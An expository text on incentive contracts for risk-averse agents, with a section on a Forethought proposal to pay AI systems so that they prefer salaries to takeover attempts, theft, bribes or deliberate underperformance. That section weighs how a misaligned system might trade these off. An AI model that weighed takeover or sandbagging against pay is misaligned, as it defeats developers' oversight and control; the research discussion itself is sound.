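A fall in average output can restrain the agent in the same way. Palomino and Prat assume an efficient level of risk and a lower average return if the manager takes more or less. Their example of harmful risk is an asset with a low average return whose movements are mostly unrelated to the market. They suggest that money managers had accumulated this kind of risk in some of the financial crashes of the time.

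If average output falls by ½k(σ − σ*)² when the agent departs from the efficient level σ*, a CARA agent with a variance payment chooses

σ = kσ* / (k − (A − α)b), as long as k is greater than (A − α)b

With A = 0.012, k = 0.002 and σ* = 100, the agent chooses σ = 200. Average output falls by $10, and the variance payment rises from $15 to $60. Lost output deters the agent less than an equal private cost would, because the agent bears only a share b of the loss.

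These two costs grow with the square of the change in σ, as the variance payment does for large σ. A cost that grows more slowly doesn't stop the agent from seeking large risks. Suppose each unit of σ lowers average output by 10 cents. At A = 0.012, taking risk leaves the agent worse off than taking none if σ is below 200, and better off if σ is above 200. At σ = 1,000 the agent is $200 better off, while average output falls by $100. A principal that tested this contract only on small risks would see a cautious agent and might conclude that the payment was safe.

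Where risk raises average output, the agent can take too much of it even if A is below α. Suppose each unit of σ adds 50 cents to the average and the agent has no other cost. The agent then chooses σ = m / ((α − A)b). The joint gain is the extra output minus the agent's cost of bearing risk, and a fixed fee can divide it between the two sides:

| A | Chosen σ | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $37.50 |
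| 0.005 | 200 | $50 |
| 0.0075 | 400 | $0 |
| 0.009 | 1,000 | −$750 |

If the principal is risk-neutral and the agent's share b is fixed, the joint gain is largest at A = α(1 − b). The best payment covers 50% of the agent's risk premium when the share is 50%, and 90% when the share is 10%. Full compensation is too much because the agent would receive part of the extra output while bearing none of the cost of the risk.

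This rule also leaves some room for error in estimating α. With a half share, the principal would have to overestimate α by a factor of two before the agent wanted unlimited risk. With a 10% share, an overestimate of about 11% is enough.

### Errors over several stages

An overpaid CARA agent doesn't become more cautious as its winnings grow, so it makes the same gamble at every stage. In the first example, over twenty independent stages at σ = 1,000, the agent would gain $5,000 and the principal would spend $30,000 on variance payments.

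The agent may also be able to choose which task to do next. Suppose the principal attaches a fixed premium to each task, based on its estimate of the risk. Among tasks with the same average pay, the agent will take the one whose premium exceeds its true cost by the most. The principal can therefore overpay even if its estimates are right on average. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10, and the agent knows the true costs, the best of two tasks pays about $5.60 too much on average, the best of ten about $15.40, and the best of a hundred about $25. Over twenty stages with ten fresh tasks at each stage, the expected overpayment is about $308.

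A fixed premium gives the agent no reason to seek risk within a task, but it can still attract the agent to a risky task if the premium is too high. Errors in the premium are likely to be larger, in dollars, for riskier tasks. A 20% overestimate adds $2.50 to a true premium of $12.50 and $250 to one of $1,250. The agent won't choose tasks whose premiums are too low, so the principal gets no results it could use to correct those estimates. But the principal can learn something from the agent's choices. If the agent keeps picking one kind of task, the premium for that kind is probably too high.

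An agent paid for measured variability may be able to collect the payment without taking any risk. Suppose an agent with a half share records $500 of testing output as development output. Development then comes in $500 above forecast and testing $500 below. Total output and the agent's share of it are unchanged, but a principal that pays for each stage's squared gap from the forecast, at A = 0.012, pays an extra $375 for each stage. This manipulation works whatever the agent's α. The principal could prevent it by measuring the gap only for the project as a whole, but would then have fewer observations for judging the risk.

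### Capping or dictating the risk

A principal that fears extreme risk could cap the variance payment. In the first example, if the payment stops rising at σ = 200, it never exceeds $60. The agent gains $10 at σ = 200 but would lose $52.50 at σ = 300, where it would bear more risk for the same pay. The agent therefore chooses σ = 200.

The principal could overpay on purpose and use the cap to set the level of risk it wants. It would then need to know the right level of risk, but it would need only a rough upper limit for α. In the pump example, a cap of $15 at A = 0.012 makes the untried design worth about $25 to the engineer, compared with $53 for the new design.

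A cap based on σ is only as accurate as the estimate of σ. With ten independent, normally distributed results and a known average, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 45% of the true value. Reducing it to 10% takes two hundred results. A project with a few stages doesn't provide that many unless the principal can observe progress within each stage.

The principal could instead tell the agent which method to use, if it can check that the agent obeys. Palomino and Prat note that large institutional investors may be able to monitor their money managers, but most smaller investors lack the time or knowledge and see only the realized return. Even an investor who sees the portfolio may know less precisely than the manager how its contents affect the average return and the variance. They argue that an investor who knew this as well as the manager would not have hired one.

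Knowing the total risk also doesn't reveal where it comes from. Cvitanić and colleagues consider a portfolio of two risky assets with independent price movements. By watching the portfolio's value continuously, the investor can work out the sum of the squares of the two holdings, but not the size of each. The investor could therefore enforce a limit on total risk while the manager held too much of the wrong asset. If the investor can also observe one asset's price and write it into the contract, the investor can work out both holdings. A suitable contract can then achieve the same result as the investor choosing the holdings directly, provided that the manager, when indifferent, does what the investor prefers.

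## Paying a risk-averse agent to act as if it were risk-neutral

The manufacturer can also cancel the engineer's dislike of risk by making pay rise faster and faster with output, so that the extra dollars for a good result make up for the smaller utility of each extra dollar. This method uses only the results, whereas a variance payment requires the manufacturer to estimate how much risk the engineer takes.

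### Making utility linear in results

Let G be the total score for the work, such as the value in dollars that the engineer adds to the pump. Under a plain share, pay is linear in G, so a risk-averse agent's utility flattens out as G rises. To make utility linear, the principal picks a scale β and sets the pay w so that

u(w) = u(0) + βG

Total pay is then the inverse utility function applied to a linear function of the score. The agent's expected utility is u(0) plus β times the average score, so it ranks its options by average score, as a risk-neutral agent would.

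For a CARA agent with no starting wealth, the condition becomes 1 − exp(−αw) = βG, which gives

pay = −(1/α) ln(1 − βG)

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the payments are:

| Score | Total pay | Rate of pay per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| 500 | $69 | $0.20 |
| 900 | $230 | $1 |
| 990 | $461 | $10 |
| 999 | $691 | $100 |
| 1,000 | Infinite | – |

If each point is a dollar of output, the agent starts with a 10% share. Above 900 points, the principal pays more than a dollar for each extra dollar of output.

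The pump can add more than $1,000, so the manufacturer needs a smaller scale. At β = 0.0002, the three development methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average output | Pay if it works | Average pay | Worth to engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the existing pump | $400 | $8.34 | $8.34 | $8.34 |
| New design | $500 | $22.31 | $11.16 | $10.54 |
| Untried design | $300 | $91.63 | $9.16 | $6.19 |

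The engineer ranks the methods by average output. The untried design comes last even though it pays more on average than adapting the existing pump. The result of development doesn't affect the choice of test, because each extra dollar of output adds the same utility whatever the total so far. A $1,400 target bonus, by contrast, made the choice of test depend on how development went.

Two risky stages are worth about $22 to the engineer under this schedule, so the manufacturer must add a fixed fee of about $48 to match the $70 repair work. Wealth doesn't change a CARA agent's choices, so the fee doesn't change how the engineer responds to the schedule. For the same reason, the manufacturer doesn't need to know how much the engineer already owns, although it does need to know α.

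### Why some payments are infinite

CARA utility never exceeds 1, so it cannot keep rising linearly with the agent's points. At β = 0.001, each point must add 0.001 to the agent's utility, and no finite payment is enough at 1,000 points. The first 900 points cost the principal $230, the next 90 cost another $230, and the next 9 cost $230 again.

If the agent's utility has no upper bound, the required payment is finite at every score. For an agent with logarithmic utility and $100 in savings, the corresponding schedule is 100 × (exp(βG) − 1), which also starts at 10 cents per point when β = 0.001. It pays $172 for a score of 1,000, about $14,700 for 5,000 and about $2.2 million for 10,000, which few principals could afford.

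With a CARA agent, the principal has to cap the score or keep β below 1 divided by the highest possible score. A cap leaves the agent no reason to produce more than the cap, while lowering β weakens the incentive everywhere. For scores of up to a million, β must be below 0.000001, and at α = 0.01 the first extra point then pays less than a hundredth of a cent. The highest possible score must also take into account options that the principal doesn't want the agent to use. For example, the untried design raises the pump's highest possible total from $2,000 to $4,000, which halves the largest β the manufacturer can use.

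The schedule also makes the agent care only about average output, whereas the manufacturer wants to maximize output minus pay. Suppose β = 0.001 and the agent can choose between a sure output of $500 and a 50.1% chance of $999. The agent takes the gamble, which raises average output by 50 cents and average pay by $277.

The manufacturer could instead make the agent's utility linear in what is left after pay. The pay w then has to satisfy

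1 − exp(−αw) = β(G − w)

At the same α and β, this schedule pays $58 for an output of $500, $175 for $1,000 and about $1,000 for $2,000. The agent refuses the gamble above, and pay is finite at every score. But because the left side never exceeds 1, the manufacturer never keeps more than 1/β, which is $1,000 here. Nearly every extra dollar of output beyond about $2,000 goes to the agent.

### What happens if the principal misjudges risk aversion

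Suppose the principal designs the first schedule for a coefficient A, but the agent's true coefficient is α. The agent's utility is then

1 − (1 − βG)^(α/A)

If the agent's true risk aversion is half the assumed value, its utility from a score of G becomes 1 − √(1 − βG), which curves upward. At β = 0.001, a sure score of 500 gives a utility of 0.293, while a 50:50 chance of 0 or 999 gives an expected utility of 0.484. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, even though it has a slightly lower average score and costs the principal $345 on average instead of $69.

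The next table shows how much risk the agent will take when the principal assumes 0.01. The middle column gives the chance of scoring 999, rather than 0, at which the agent is indifferent between that gamble and a sure 500.

| True α | Chance of 999 equal to a sure 500 | Average score at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 75% | 749 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.009 | 47% | 465 |
| 0.005 | 30% | 302 |
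| 0 | 10% | 100 |

These figures follow from the pay formula. Forethought does not state them, although its proposal uses the same kind of pay. As with a variance payment on a plain share, any overestimate of α makes the agent want more variability at the same average. Here, a larger overestimate also makes the agent willing to give up more average output for that variability. In this example, the agent will give up at most about 35 points for an error of a tenth and at most about 198 for an error of a half.

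The schedule is designed to reward gambling, and only the agent's own dislike of risk limits how much it gambles. A schedule that pays less for each extra point than for the last would remove that reward. If the principal underestimates α, the agent is too cautious. With a true α of 0.02, for example, it would choose a sure 500 over a 70% chance of 999.

### A payment rule for training AI systems

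In June 2026, Forethought proposed using this kind of pay to train AI systems. Forethought worries that a system might end up with goals its developers didn't intend and try to seize power to pursue them. If the system dislikes risk in resources such as money and computing power, it may prefer a likely salary to a takeover attempt that is less likely to succeed. Developers could then afford to pay it to cooperate.

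They could also pay it to stop underperforming on purpose. In one example, doing a task well would lower a system's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A system with α = 0.01 would do the task for $1.99, whereas a risk-neutral one would require almost 2% of the universe.

The payment rule is for reinforcement learning, in which a system receives numerical rewards for what it does and changes to earn more of them. Developers would pay the system real resources alongside the rewards and show it each payment. Training already pushes the system toward the behavior with the highest average total reward. If the payments make CARA utility linear in that total, that behavior is also best for an agent with the chosen risk aversion α. The developers choose α and try to instill it, whereas the principal in an ordinary contract has to discover the agent's risk aversion.

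Let rₜ be the reward at step t, and let Wₜ be the system's starting wealth plus its payments up to that step, in present value. The rule makes each step's gain in utility proportional to its reward:

u(Wₜ) − u(Wₜ₋₁) = βγᵗ⁻¹rₜ

Here γ is the rate at which training discounts later rewards. When the steps are added up, all the intermediate utilities cancel, so the total gain in utility is β times the total discounted reward. Solving for the payment at step t under CARA gives

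Pₜ = −(1/(αηᵗ⁻¹)) ln(1 − βγᵗ⁻¹rₜ exp(αWₜ₋₁))

where η is the rate at which the developers want the system to discount later payments. With no discounting and no starting wealth, the payments add up to −(1/α) ln(1 − βG), as before.

At α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, a system that earns rewards of 500, then 400, then 90 receives payments of $69, $161 and $230. The smallest reward brings the largest payment because the system is already rich by then. The rule imposes a fine when a reward is negative. If the system then loses 490 points, it must give back $391, which the developers can collect only if the system hasn't spent the money.

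The logarithm is defined only if βγᵗ⁻¹rₜ exp(αWₜ₋₁) stays below 1, so Forethought caps both the reward and the system's wealth and then chooses a small enough β. The payments depend heavily on the wealth cap. Suppose no reward exceeds 100, wealth cannot exceed $500 before a payment, and the developers set β at half the largest value these caps allow. For a reward of 100, a system with no money then gets 34 cents, and one with $500 gets $69. If the developers raise the wealth cap to $1,000 and again set β at half its maximum, the system with no money gets about a fifth of a cent for the same reward.

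The rule has no effect on risk attitudes if the total reward can take only two values. If the only results are pass and fail, for example, every system that prefers more money to less tries to maximize its chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk. Forethought replies that training often includes other adjustments, such as penalties for long answers, which create more than two possible totals. Developers could also let the system bet on its own success. One advantage of the rule is that developers never need to know the odds the system assigns to each result, since they pay only for rewards it has earned.

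### How well AI systems match the assumed risk aversion

Current models don't behave like CARA agents unless developers train them to. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums for gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5% of the average payoff at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at the highest. For GPT 5.6 Sol, it rose from zero to about 8%. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral.

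An agent with α = 0.01 also has a premium of about 5% for a 50% chance of $20. But it values a 50% chance of $20 million at only $69, whereas an agent with a 15% premium values it at $8.5 million. No single α fits both ends of this range, so a schedule designed from small gambles would greatly overestimate the models' risk aversion at high stakes. The benchmark includes a similar warning that an experiment at one scale cannot describe these models' risk attitudes.

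Training can bring models closer to the target, but not reliably. Dhoot and colleagues gave four open models written descriptions of a character with α = 0.01 and trained them to behave as if the description were always present. On gambles where such an agent would be nearly indifferent, one of the trained models was too cautious every time. Models trained on worked examples often took too much risk when they could choose how much to stake instead of picking from a list of options, and many staked their whole budget. Neither experiment tested Forethought's payment rule.

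The choice of target also involves a trade-off. Forethought calculates that if α were 0.000001, the payment in its main example would rise from $394 to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. A system with too high an α would accept smaller payments, but it might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394. The system prefers the work at α = 0.01, but prefers the theft once α exceeds about 0.07.

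### Objections about usefulness

Alex Mallen, who had earlier argued for satisfying AI systems' preferences when this takes few resources, objected that developers want AI systems to do some risky things, such as acquiring resources to solve a hard problem. Elliott Thornley, who wrote the Forethought proposal with William MacAskill, replied that the systems would be risk-averse only about their own resources. He argued that hedge funds already face this problem. Most traders dislike risking their own wealth, so funds design salaries and bonuses that make traders closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

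The payment formula supports this reply in principle, but the incentive becomes very weak when results vary widely. For a company whose results could reach $1 trillion, β cannot exceed one trillionth. An extra $1 billion of output then adds 0.001 to the utility of a system with α = 0.01, as much as its first ten cents would. If the system had no savings and expected no punishment, it would give up that extra output to steal eleven cents. The hedge fund comparison also leaves out losses. The formula requires a fine for each loss, but traders rarely have to pay back what they lose.

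Another worry is that the systems will stop trying as they get richer, because each extra dollar adds less utility. Forethought answers that the utility function describes choices between gambles and doesn't determine how hard a system works. People slack off when rich because effort is unpleasant, and developers may be able to train systems that don't mind effort. If they can't, a generous salary makes the systems harder to motivate. A system sure of $800 has a utility of 0.9997 out of a maximum of 1, so no bonus could motivate work that lowers its utility by more than 0.0003. The inverse-utility rule keeps the reward for each point constant in utility as the system gets richer, but only by paying ever larger sums.

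Mallen also argued that payment can only buy work as good as the principal can measure, which would be a serious limit for AI safety research. Forethought again proposes postponing payment, this time with a bonus that depends on humanity surviving and approving of the work. Meanwhile, the system can earn a wage for following instructions and not doing anything suspicious. The wage doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the system's conclusions, so the system has no reason to flatter. Forethought's general condition is that the system must think good work is more likely to bring payment than bad work or rebellion.

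A small difference in these odds is enough only if good work takes the system no more effort than bad work. If good work raises its chance of payment by one percentage point, even an unlimited bonus adds less than 0.01 to its expected utility. Risk-aversion training may also make late bonuses less effective, since Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their models became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

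Mallen next worried that rivals could cheaply bribe a system that is content with so little. According to Forethought, once offers reach about $500, the system cares almost entirely about how likely it is to get the money. Developers can build a record of paying, and the system can never be sure that a rival's offer isn't a test. But if the system trusted the rival more, a small bribe would be enough. A 60% chance of about $180 from the rival would match a 51% chance of $394 from the developers.

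A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned a plan to pay AI systems for revealing unintended goals, pointing out that employees who could earn a reward by confessing to disloyalty might become disloyal in order to confess. Forethought replied that developers would pay the system first, giving it perhaps $1,000 to spend as it liked, and would learn what it wanted from what it bought. Similarly, a company could test an employee who claims to care only about the company's success by giving the employee $10 million and seeing whether the money comes back. This works only if the system believes the offer is real, because a system that expects its developers to judge its purchases has a reason to hand the money back.

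A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the possibility that risk aversion could also make a system too wary to accept any deal. Thornley suggested promising the system $1,000 with few conditions. He also said he wasn't confident that risk aversion would carry over to situations very unlike those in training. The commenter doubted that companies would deploy a system that had accepted such a deal, and thought they might keep retraining it until it refused, which could select for systems with more worrying motives.

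## Many small stages: how continuous-time contracts account for risk

The schedule in the previous section offers ever larger payments for very good results. Mirrlees's example instead combines a flat wage with harsh but rare punishments for very bad results. Such punishments can motivate an agent while exposing it to almost no risk, but only if the agent chooses its effort once and cannot adjust it later. If the agent can see how each stage has gone and adjust its effort, a plain share of the total can be the best contract.

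### Rare penalties in a one-stage task

In his lecture in *The Nobel Prizes* (2018), Holmström credits Mirrlees with the first general study of how to motivate an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (1999), Mirrlees gives general conditions under which pay based on observable results can approximate the ideal outcome.

Suppose output follows the bell curve, and work raises its average by one standard deviation and costs the agent c in utility. The agent gets a flat wage, minus a penalty worth D in utility if output falls below a threshold. Let p be the chance of the penalty if the agent works and q the chance if it idles. The agent works if D(q − p) is at least c. The smallest penalty that achieves this costs a working agent, on average,

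pD = c / (q/p − 1)

As the threshold falls, both chances shrink, but p shrinks so much faster that q/p grows without limit. The average cost of the penalty therefore approaches zero.

| Threshold, in standard deviations below a working agent's average | Chance of penalty if the agent works | Chance if it idles | Penalty needed | Average cost to a working agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4c | 0.17c |
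| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 759c | 0.024c |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.5 million × c | 0.0035c |

The monetary penalty can be modest because CARA utility falls exponentially as the agent's debt grows. With α = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the penalty in the last row would leave the agent about $1,280 in debt.

In the one-stage model in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every result is possible at every level of effort, so no result proves that the agent idled. The penalty works without such proof because very bad results are far more likely after idling.

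Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, point out that an agent with many possible strategies can undermine and exploit complicated, nonlinear contracts. Suppose the agent in the last row works gradually and sees output accumulate. If the job has gone exactly as expected by the halfway point, only half the variance remains. If the agent idles for the second half, its chance of ending below the threshold is about 4 in a quadrillion. Idling saves it half of c and adds an expected penalty of roughly a hundred-millionth of c. The agent has a reason to work only when output comes close to the threshold, which almost never happens.

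Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when the agent has this much freedom, a good rule has to work well in many circumstances and so cannot be complicated.

### Why a linear share is best

Their model, in which a CARA agent gets the same bonus for every sale, divides a task into many short stages. In each stage, one of a few observable events happens, such as a sale or no sale. The agent's effort changes the odds of each event but costs the agent money. The agent sees each result before choosing its effort for the next stage.

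Under CARA, what the agent has already earned doesn't affect how it responds to a bonus, so the best bonus for a sale in the last stage is the same whatever happened earlier. In the stage before, the agent knows that the last stage will be worth the same sure sum to it however the current one turns out. It faces the same choice as in the last stage, so the same bonus is best. Repeating the argument back to the first stage gives one bonus for every stage, which makes total pay linear in total sales.

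Holmström and Milgrom find that when there are N kinds of event, the best contract is linear in N running counts, one for each kind, however many periods there are. If the principal can observe only a broader total, such as revenue or profit, the best contract is linear in that total.

To get to continuous time, let each stage last a short time Δ and move output up or down by σ√Δ. If the agent's effort is a, let the chance of an upward step be ½(1 + a√Δ/σ). The average change in output is then aΔ, and its variance is σ²Δ − a²Δ². For very short stages the second term of the variance is negligible, so effort shifts the average but not the volatility. In the limit, output X follows

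dX = a dt + σ dB

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any interval is normally distributed with a variance equal to the interval's length.

Harsh penalties also no longer help when stages are short. With σ = 10, a = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the chance of a downward step is 49.5% if the agent works and 50% if it idles. A severe penalty for a downward step would therefore fall on a working agent almost as often as on an idle one.

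The variance formula for the risk premium also becomes exact as the steps get smaller. An agent with α = 0.01 that bears a total risk with a standard deviation of $100 needs a premium of $43.38 if the risk comes as one step of $100 up or down, $48.05 if it comes as four steps of $50, and $49.92 if it comes as a hundred steps of $10. The variance formula gives $50 in all three cases.

The best contract in a model with discrete stages doesn't automatically approach the continuous-time one as the stages get shorter. Sannikov cites Hellwig and Schmidt (2002) on the conditions under which a discrete-time model converges to Holmström and Milgrom's solution. He also cites Biais and colleagues, who study a different problem, in which a manager can secretly divert cash, and prove that the discrete-time contracts approach the continuous-time one as the manager acts more often.

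Edmans and Gabaix, in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, list four assumptions behind Holmström and Milgrom's result: CARA utility, effort that costs money, normally distributed noise and continuous time. Edmans and Gabaix obtain simple contracts without CARA, normal noise or continuous time by assuming that the agent sees each period's noise before acting. The agent then knows exactly how much extra pay a little more effort would bring, so the reward needed for a given effort doesn't depend on the agent's risk aversion, which principals find hard to observe.

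### How large the share and the premium should be

Once the best contract is known to be linear, finding it takes only a little calculus. Holmström and Milgrom note in their 1985 working paper that the principal can solve the problem as if it were limited to linear contracts in a one-period task.

Suppose each unit of effort adds $1 to average output per unit of time, and effort a costs the agent ka²/2. If the agent gets a fixed fee f plus a share b of output, its certainty equivalent per unit of time is

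f + ba − ½ka² − ½αb²σ²

The agent chooses a = b/k, because at that point a little more effort costs as much as it earns. The principal sets the fee so that the agent just accepts, and keeps the rest of the joint gain:

a − ½ka² − ½αb²σ² = b/k − b²/(2k) − ½αb²σ²

This is largest where 1/k − b/k − αbσ² = 0, which gives Holmström's formula for the best share, with k as c″:

b = 1 / (1 + αkσ²)

The next table uses α = 0.01 and k = 1. In the last two columns, the principal insists on an effort of 1, which would be ideal if risk didn't matter. At k = 1, that requires giving the agent all of the output.

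| σ | Best share | Premium at the best share | Premium at an effort of 1 | Joint gain at an effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | $0.005 | $0.005 | $0.495 |
| 10 | 0.50 | $0.125 | $0.50 | $0 |
| 30 | 0.10 | $0.045 | $4.50 | −$4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | $0.005 | $50 | −$49.50 |

When σ rises from 10 to 100, the best share falls from a half to about a hundredth, and the premium also falls. At the best share, the premium never exceeds 1/(8k), or 12.5 cents here, however volatile output becomes. If the principal instead insists on full effort, the premium rises from $0.50 to $50. The principal would then have to give an agent whose alternative is worth nothing all the output plus a fee of $49.50 per unit of time.

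In this model, the premium therefore becomes very large only if the principal insists on a certain amount of effort, and the risk that comes with it, when it could accept less of both. But accepting less effort reduces the joint gain. At σ = 100 the agent does about a fiftieth of the work it does at σ = 10, and the joint gain at the best share drops from 25 cents to half a cent. If a job is worthless without full effort, the principal may do better not to hire anyone. The principal could also look for a less noisy measure of the work. If removing shocks unrelated to the agent lowered σ from 100 to 10, the joint gain would return to 25 cents.

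Misjudging α does much less damage here than it does with a variance payment. At σ = 10, if the principal's estimate of α is twice or half the true value, the share it chooses lowers the joint gain only from 25 cents to about 22. The agent here controls only its effort, and the result would change if the agent could also choose σ.

### Promised pay as the source of incentives

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent is paid at the end and does not become harder to motivate as it earns more. In Sannikov's 2008 model, the agent is paid continuously, spends the money at once and cannot save or borrow. Each extra dollar adds less to its utility as its pay rises, while effort lowers its utility however much it is paid, so a better-paid agent needs more extra money for the same effort. In the basic version, the contract never ends, and the principal can commit to any rule that links pay to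 the whole history of output.

Such a rule could be very complicated, but Sannikov shows that the principal needs to track only one number, the continuation value W, which is the utility the agent expects from the rest of the contract. The agent's incentives depend only on what lies ahead, so the principal can use the same contract after any two histories that lead to the same W. W alone would not be enough if the agent had secret savings, because its incentives would then depend on those too.

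The continuation value behaves like the balance of a debt that the principal owes the agent in utility:

dW = r(W − u(c) + h(a)) dt + rY(dX − a dt)

Here r is the rate at which both sides discount the future, u(c) is the utility of current pay c, and h(a) is the utility the agent loses from effort a. The debt grows with interest, falls as the principal pays, and rises to make up for the agent's effort. The last term raises the debt when output is higher than expected and lowers it when output is lower, and Y determines by how much.

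In Sannikov's numerical example, u(c) = √c, h(a) = 0.5a² + 0.4a, r = 0.1 and σ = 1. The agent chooses the effort that maximizes Ya − h(a), so an effort of 0.5 requires Y = 0.9. If the principal owes the agent 0.5 and is paying it 0.04, the debt rises to about 0.56 over one unit of time when output is as expected. The debt rises to about 0.65 if output is one unit higher, and falls to about 0.47 if output is one unit lower.

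The volatility of W gives the agent its reason to work, but it also costs the principal money. Let F(W) be the most profit the principal can make from an agent to whom it owes W. Then rF(W) is the largest value, over all choices of pay and positive effort, of

r(a − c) + F′(W) r(W − u(c) + h(a)) + ½F″(W) r²Y²σ²

The first term is current profit, and the second is the effect of the trend in W on future profit. The third, the volatility term, is negative because F curves downward. It serves as the risk premium and likewise grows with the squares of the agent's exposure and of σ. At the same W, an effort of 1 requires Y = 1.4 and makes the volatility term about 2.4 times as large as at an effort of 0.5. Even a tiny effort requires a Y of about 0.4.

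### Late pay, retirement and dismissal

The principal can pay the agent now or promise it more later. Giving the agent one more unit of utility costs the principal 1/u′(c) if it pays now and −F′(W) if it promises more later. The best contract keeps these costs equal whenever pay is positive. When W is low, in a range Sannikov calls the probationary interval, the agent gets no pay. This lets W grow as fast as possible, which moves the agent away from the point where the relationship breaks down.

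Above that range, pay rises with W. In the example, 1/u′(c) equals 2√c, and Sannikov's equations imply that this quantity has no upward or downward trend while pay is positive. Average pay therefore rises over time. If an agent earns 4 now and will earn either 1 or 9 later with equal probability, the average of √c stays at 2, but average pay rises from 4 to 5.

The contract has a stopping point at each end:

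- **W = 0.** The agent can always idle, and its pay cannot drop below zero, so the principal has nothing left to take away. The principal stops paying, and the agent stops working.
- **A high W.** The agent has become so expensive to compensate for effort and risk that the principal lets it retire on a constant income.

Both stopping points depend on the utility function and on the assumption that the agent cannot leave. The lower one may disappear if utility can fall without limit, and the upper one may disappear under CARA when effort costs money. If the agent can quit for a job that gives it some positive value, the contract ends when W falls to that value. Sannikov's agent cannot change σ, but an agent that could might gamble near that point.

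Better outside jobs lead the principal to delay more pay, which makes W drift away from the point where the agent quits. They also lead the principal to rely more on immediate rewards, because low future pay is less of a threat to an agent that can leave. Long-term rewards become more useful if the principal can replace or promote the agent. Sannikov finds that the agent then works harder and the principal earns more. He cites a company that installed car windows and had motivated its installers only with dismissals and promotions. Productivity rose by 44% after the company introduced piece rates, and Sannikov suggests that dismissals and promotions may have played a minor role there.

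### A separate payment for the risk of each moment

Sannikov's contract doesn't separate the payment for risk from the rest of the agent's pay. Westerfield (2006), in *Optimal Dynamic Contracts with Hidden Actions in Continuous Time*, does separate it, by keeping track of the agent's financial wealth instead of its continuation value. At each moment, the pay has four parts:

- A repayment of the agent's direct costs, less the benefits it already receives
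- An amount that makes up for the agent's discounting of future wealth
- Insurance, equal to half the agent's absolute risk aversion times the variance of its wealth
- An incentive, which depends on the gap between actual output and the output expected from the agreed effort

The insurance is still given by the familiar variance formula. The formula no longer requires CARA, because the risk at each moment is so small that only the agent's risk aversion at its current wealth matters.

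This exact compensation makes the agent shortsighted, which simplifies the principal's problem. Suppose higher output today would make output less volatile tomorrow. A risk-averse agent would normally work harder to reach that calmer period. Under Westerfield's contract, the agent gains nothing from reaching it, because its insurance payments would fall along with its risk. The principal can therefore set the agent's effort through the incentive part alone.

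The contract is exact only if the principal knows the agent's utility function, its wealth and the current volatility. If the principal overestimated the agent's risk aversion, the agent would prefer the more volatile period, for the same reason that it seeks risk when the variance payment is too generous.

An agent that has received full compensation so far, and keeps the wealth it has earned, loses nothing if it leaves or the principal dismisses it at any time. The principal will often still keep the agent on at a short-term loss, because the cost of motivating the agent changes with its wealth and employing it may become profitable again.

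### When to pay lump sums

Few employers pay their workers continuously. *Sequential Optimal Contracting in Continuous Time* (Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who makes several lump-sum payments on dates fixed in advance, while the agent works continuously. In the numerical examples, the principal is risk-neutral, and the agent's utility from each payment is the square root of that payment. The agent's expected utility from the rest of the contract can never drop below zero.

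Each payment depends on how much utility the principal still owes the agent. On the earlier dates, the principal pays nothing unless the amount owed is above a threshold, and beyond that the payment increases with the amount owed. For the same amount owed, later payments are larger. In the examples with an impatient agent, the principal does best to leave some of the debt until the final date. Greater impatience lowers both the threshold for early payment and the principal's maximum profit.

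Alonso Alvarez and colleagues study timing by fixing a final payment at time 4 and varying the date of an earlier one between times 1 and 3.5. If the agent doesn't discount the future, the principal gains by making the first payment later, probably in part because a later payment can depend on more of the results. If the agent discounts at a rate of 0.05, a later first payment is better when the utility the contract must promise at the start is low, and an earlier one is better when it is relatively high.

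The principal does better with two payments than with a single final one, and over a contract of length 10, profit rises as the number of equally spaced payments goes from 5 to 10 to 30. In their 2024 preprint, Alonso Alvarez and colleagues attribute this gain to the absence of transaction costs. The gain also depends on the agent's utility function. With square-root utility and no discounting, giving the agent 2 units of utility costs 4 in one payment, 2 in two equal payments and about 0.13 in thirty.

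This saving depends on the agent valuing each payment separately. An agent that could save would spread a lump sum over time on its own. Westerfield shows that if the agent can save and borrow at the same interest rate as the principal, any two salary schedules with the same present value lead to the same choices. So the case for frequent payments is strongest for agents that have no savings and cannot borrow.

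Alonso Alvarez and colleagues also compare one long contract with four shorter ones, in which the two sides renegotiate after each payment. The long contract is better for the principal if the agent is patient. With a discount rate of 0.4, the long contract is still better when the agent requires a total utility of 0.131, but renegotiation is better when the agent requires 0.25. These results are for particular numbers and don't establish a general rule about when to renegotiate.

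### A general model of hidden effort

In *A General Model for Continuous Time Principal-Agent Problem Under Hidden Action*, by Sung, Zhang and Zhu (2026), the principal can offer a signing bonus, continuous pay during the job, and a final payment such as severance. The agent privately chooses how hard to work and how much of its savings to spend.

Pay during the job is a base rate plus a share of each change in output, so it can rise or fall sharply with the latest results. In Sannikov's model, good results raise the agent's rate of pay, and total pay to date always changes smoothly. Sung and colleagues argue that tying pay directly to changes in output improves both incentives and risk sharing.

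One example has a complete solution. The agent is risk-averse about what it spends during the job but risk-neutral about its wealth at the end, and there is no final lump sum. The best share is 1, whatever the agent's utility from spending, so the agent keeps every gain and bears every loss in output. The base rate is set so that the agent is just willing to accept the contract. The signing bonus can be any size, because a larger bonus reduces total base pay by the same amount.

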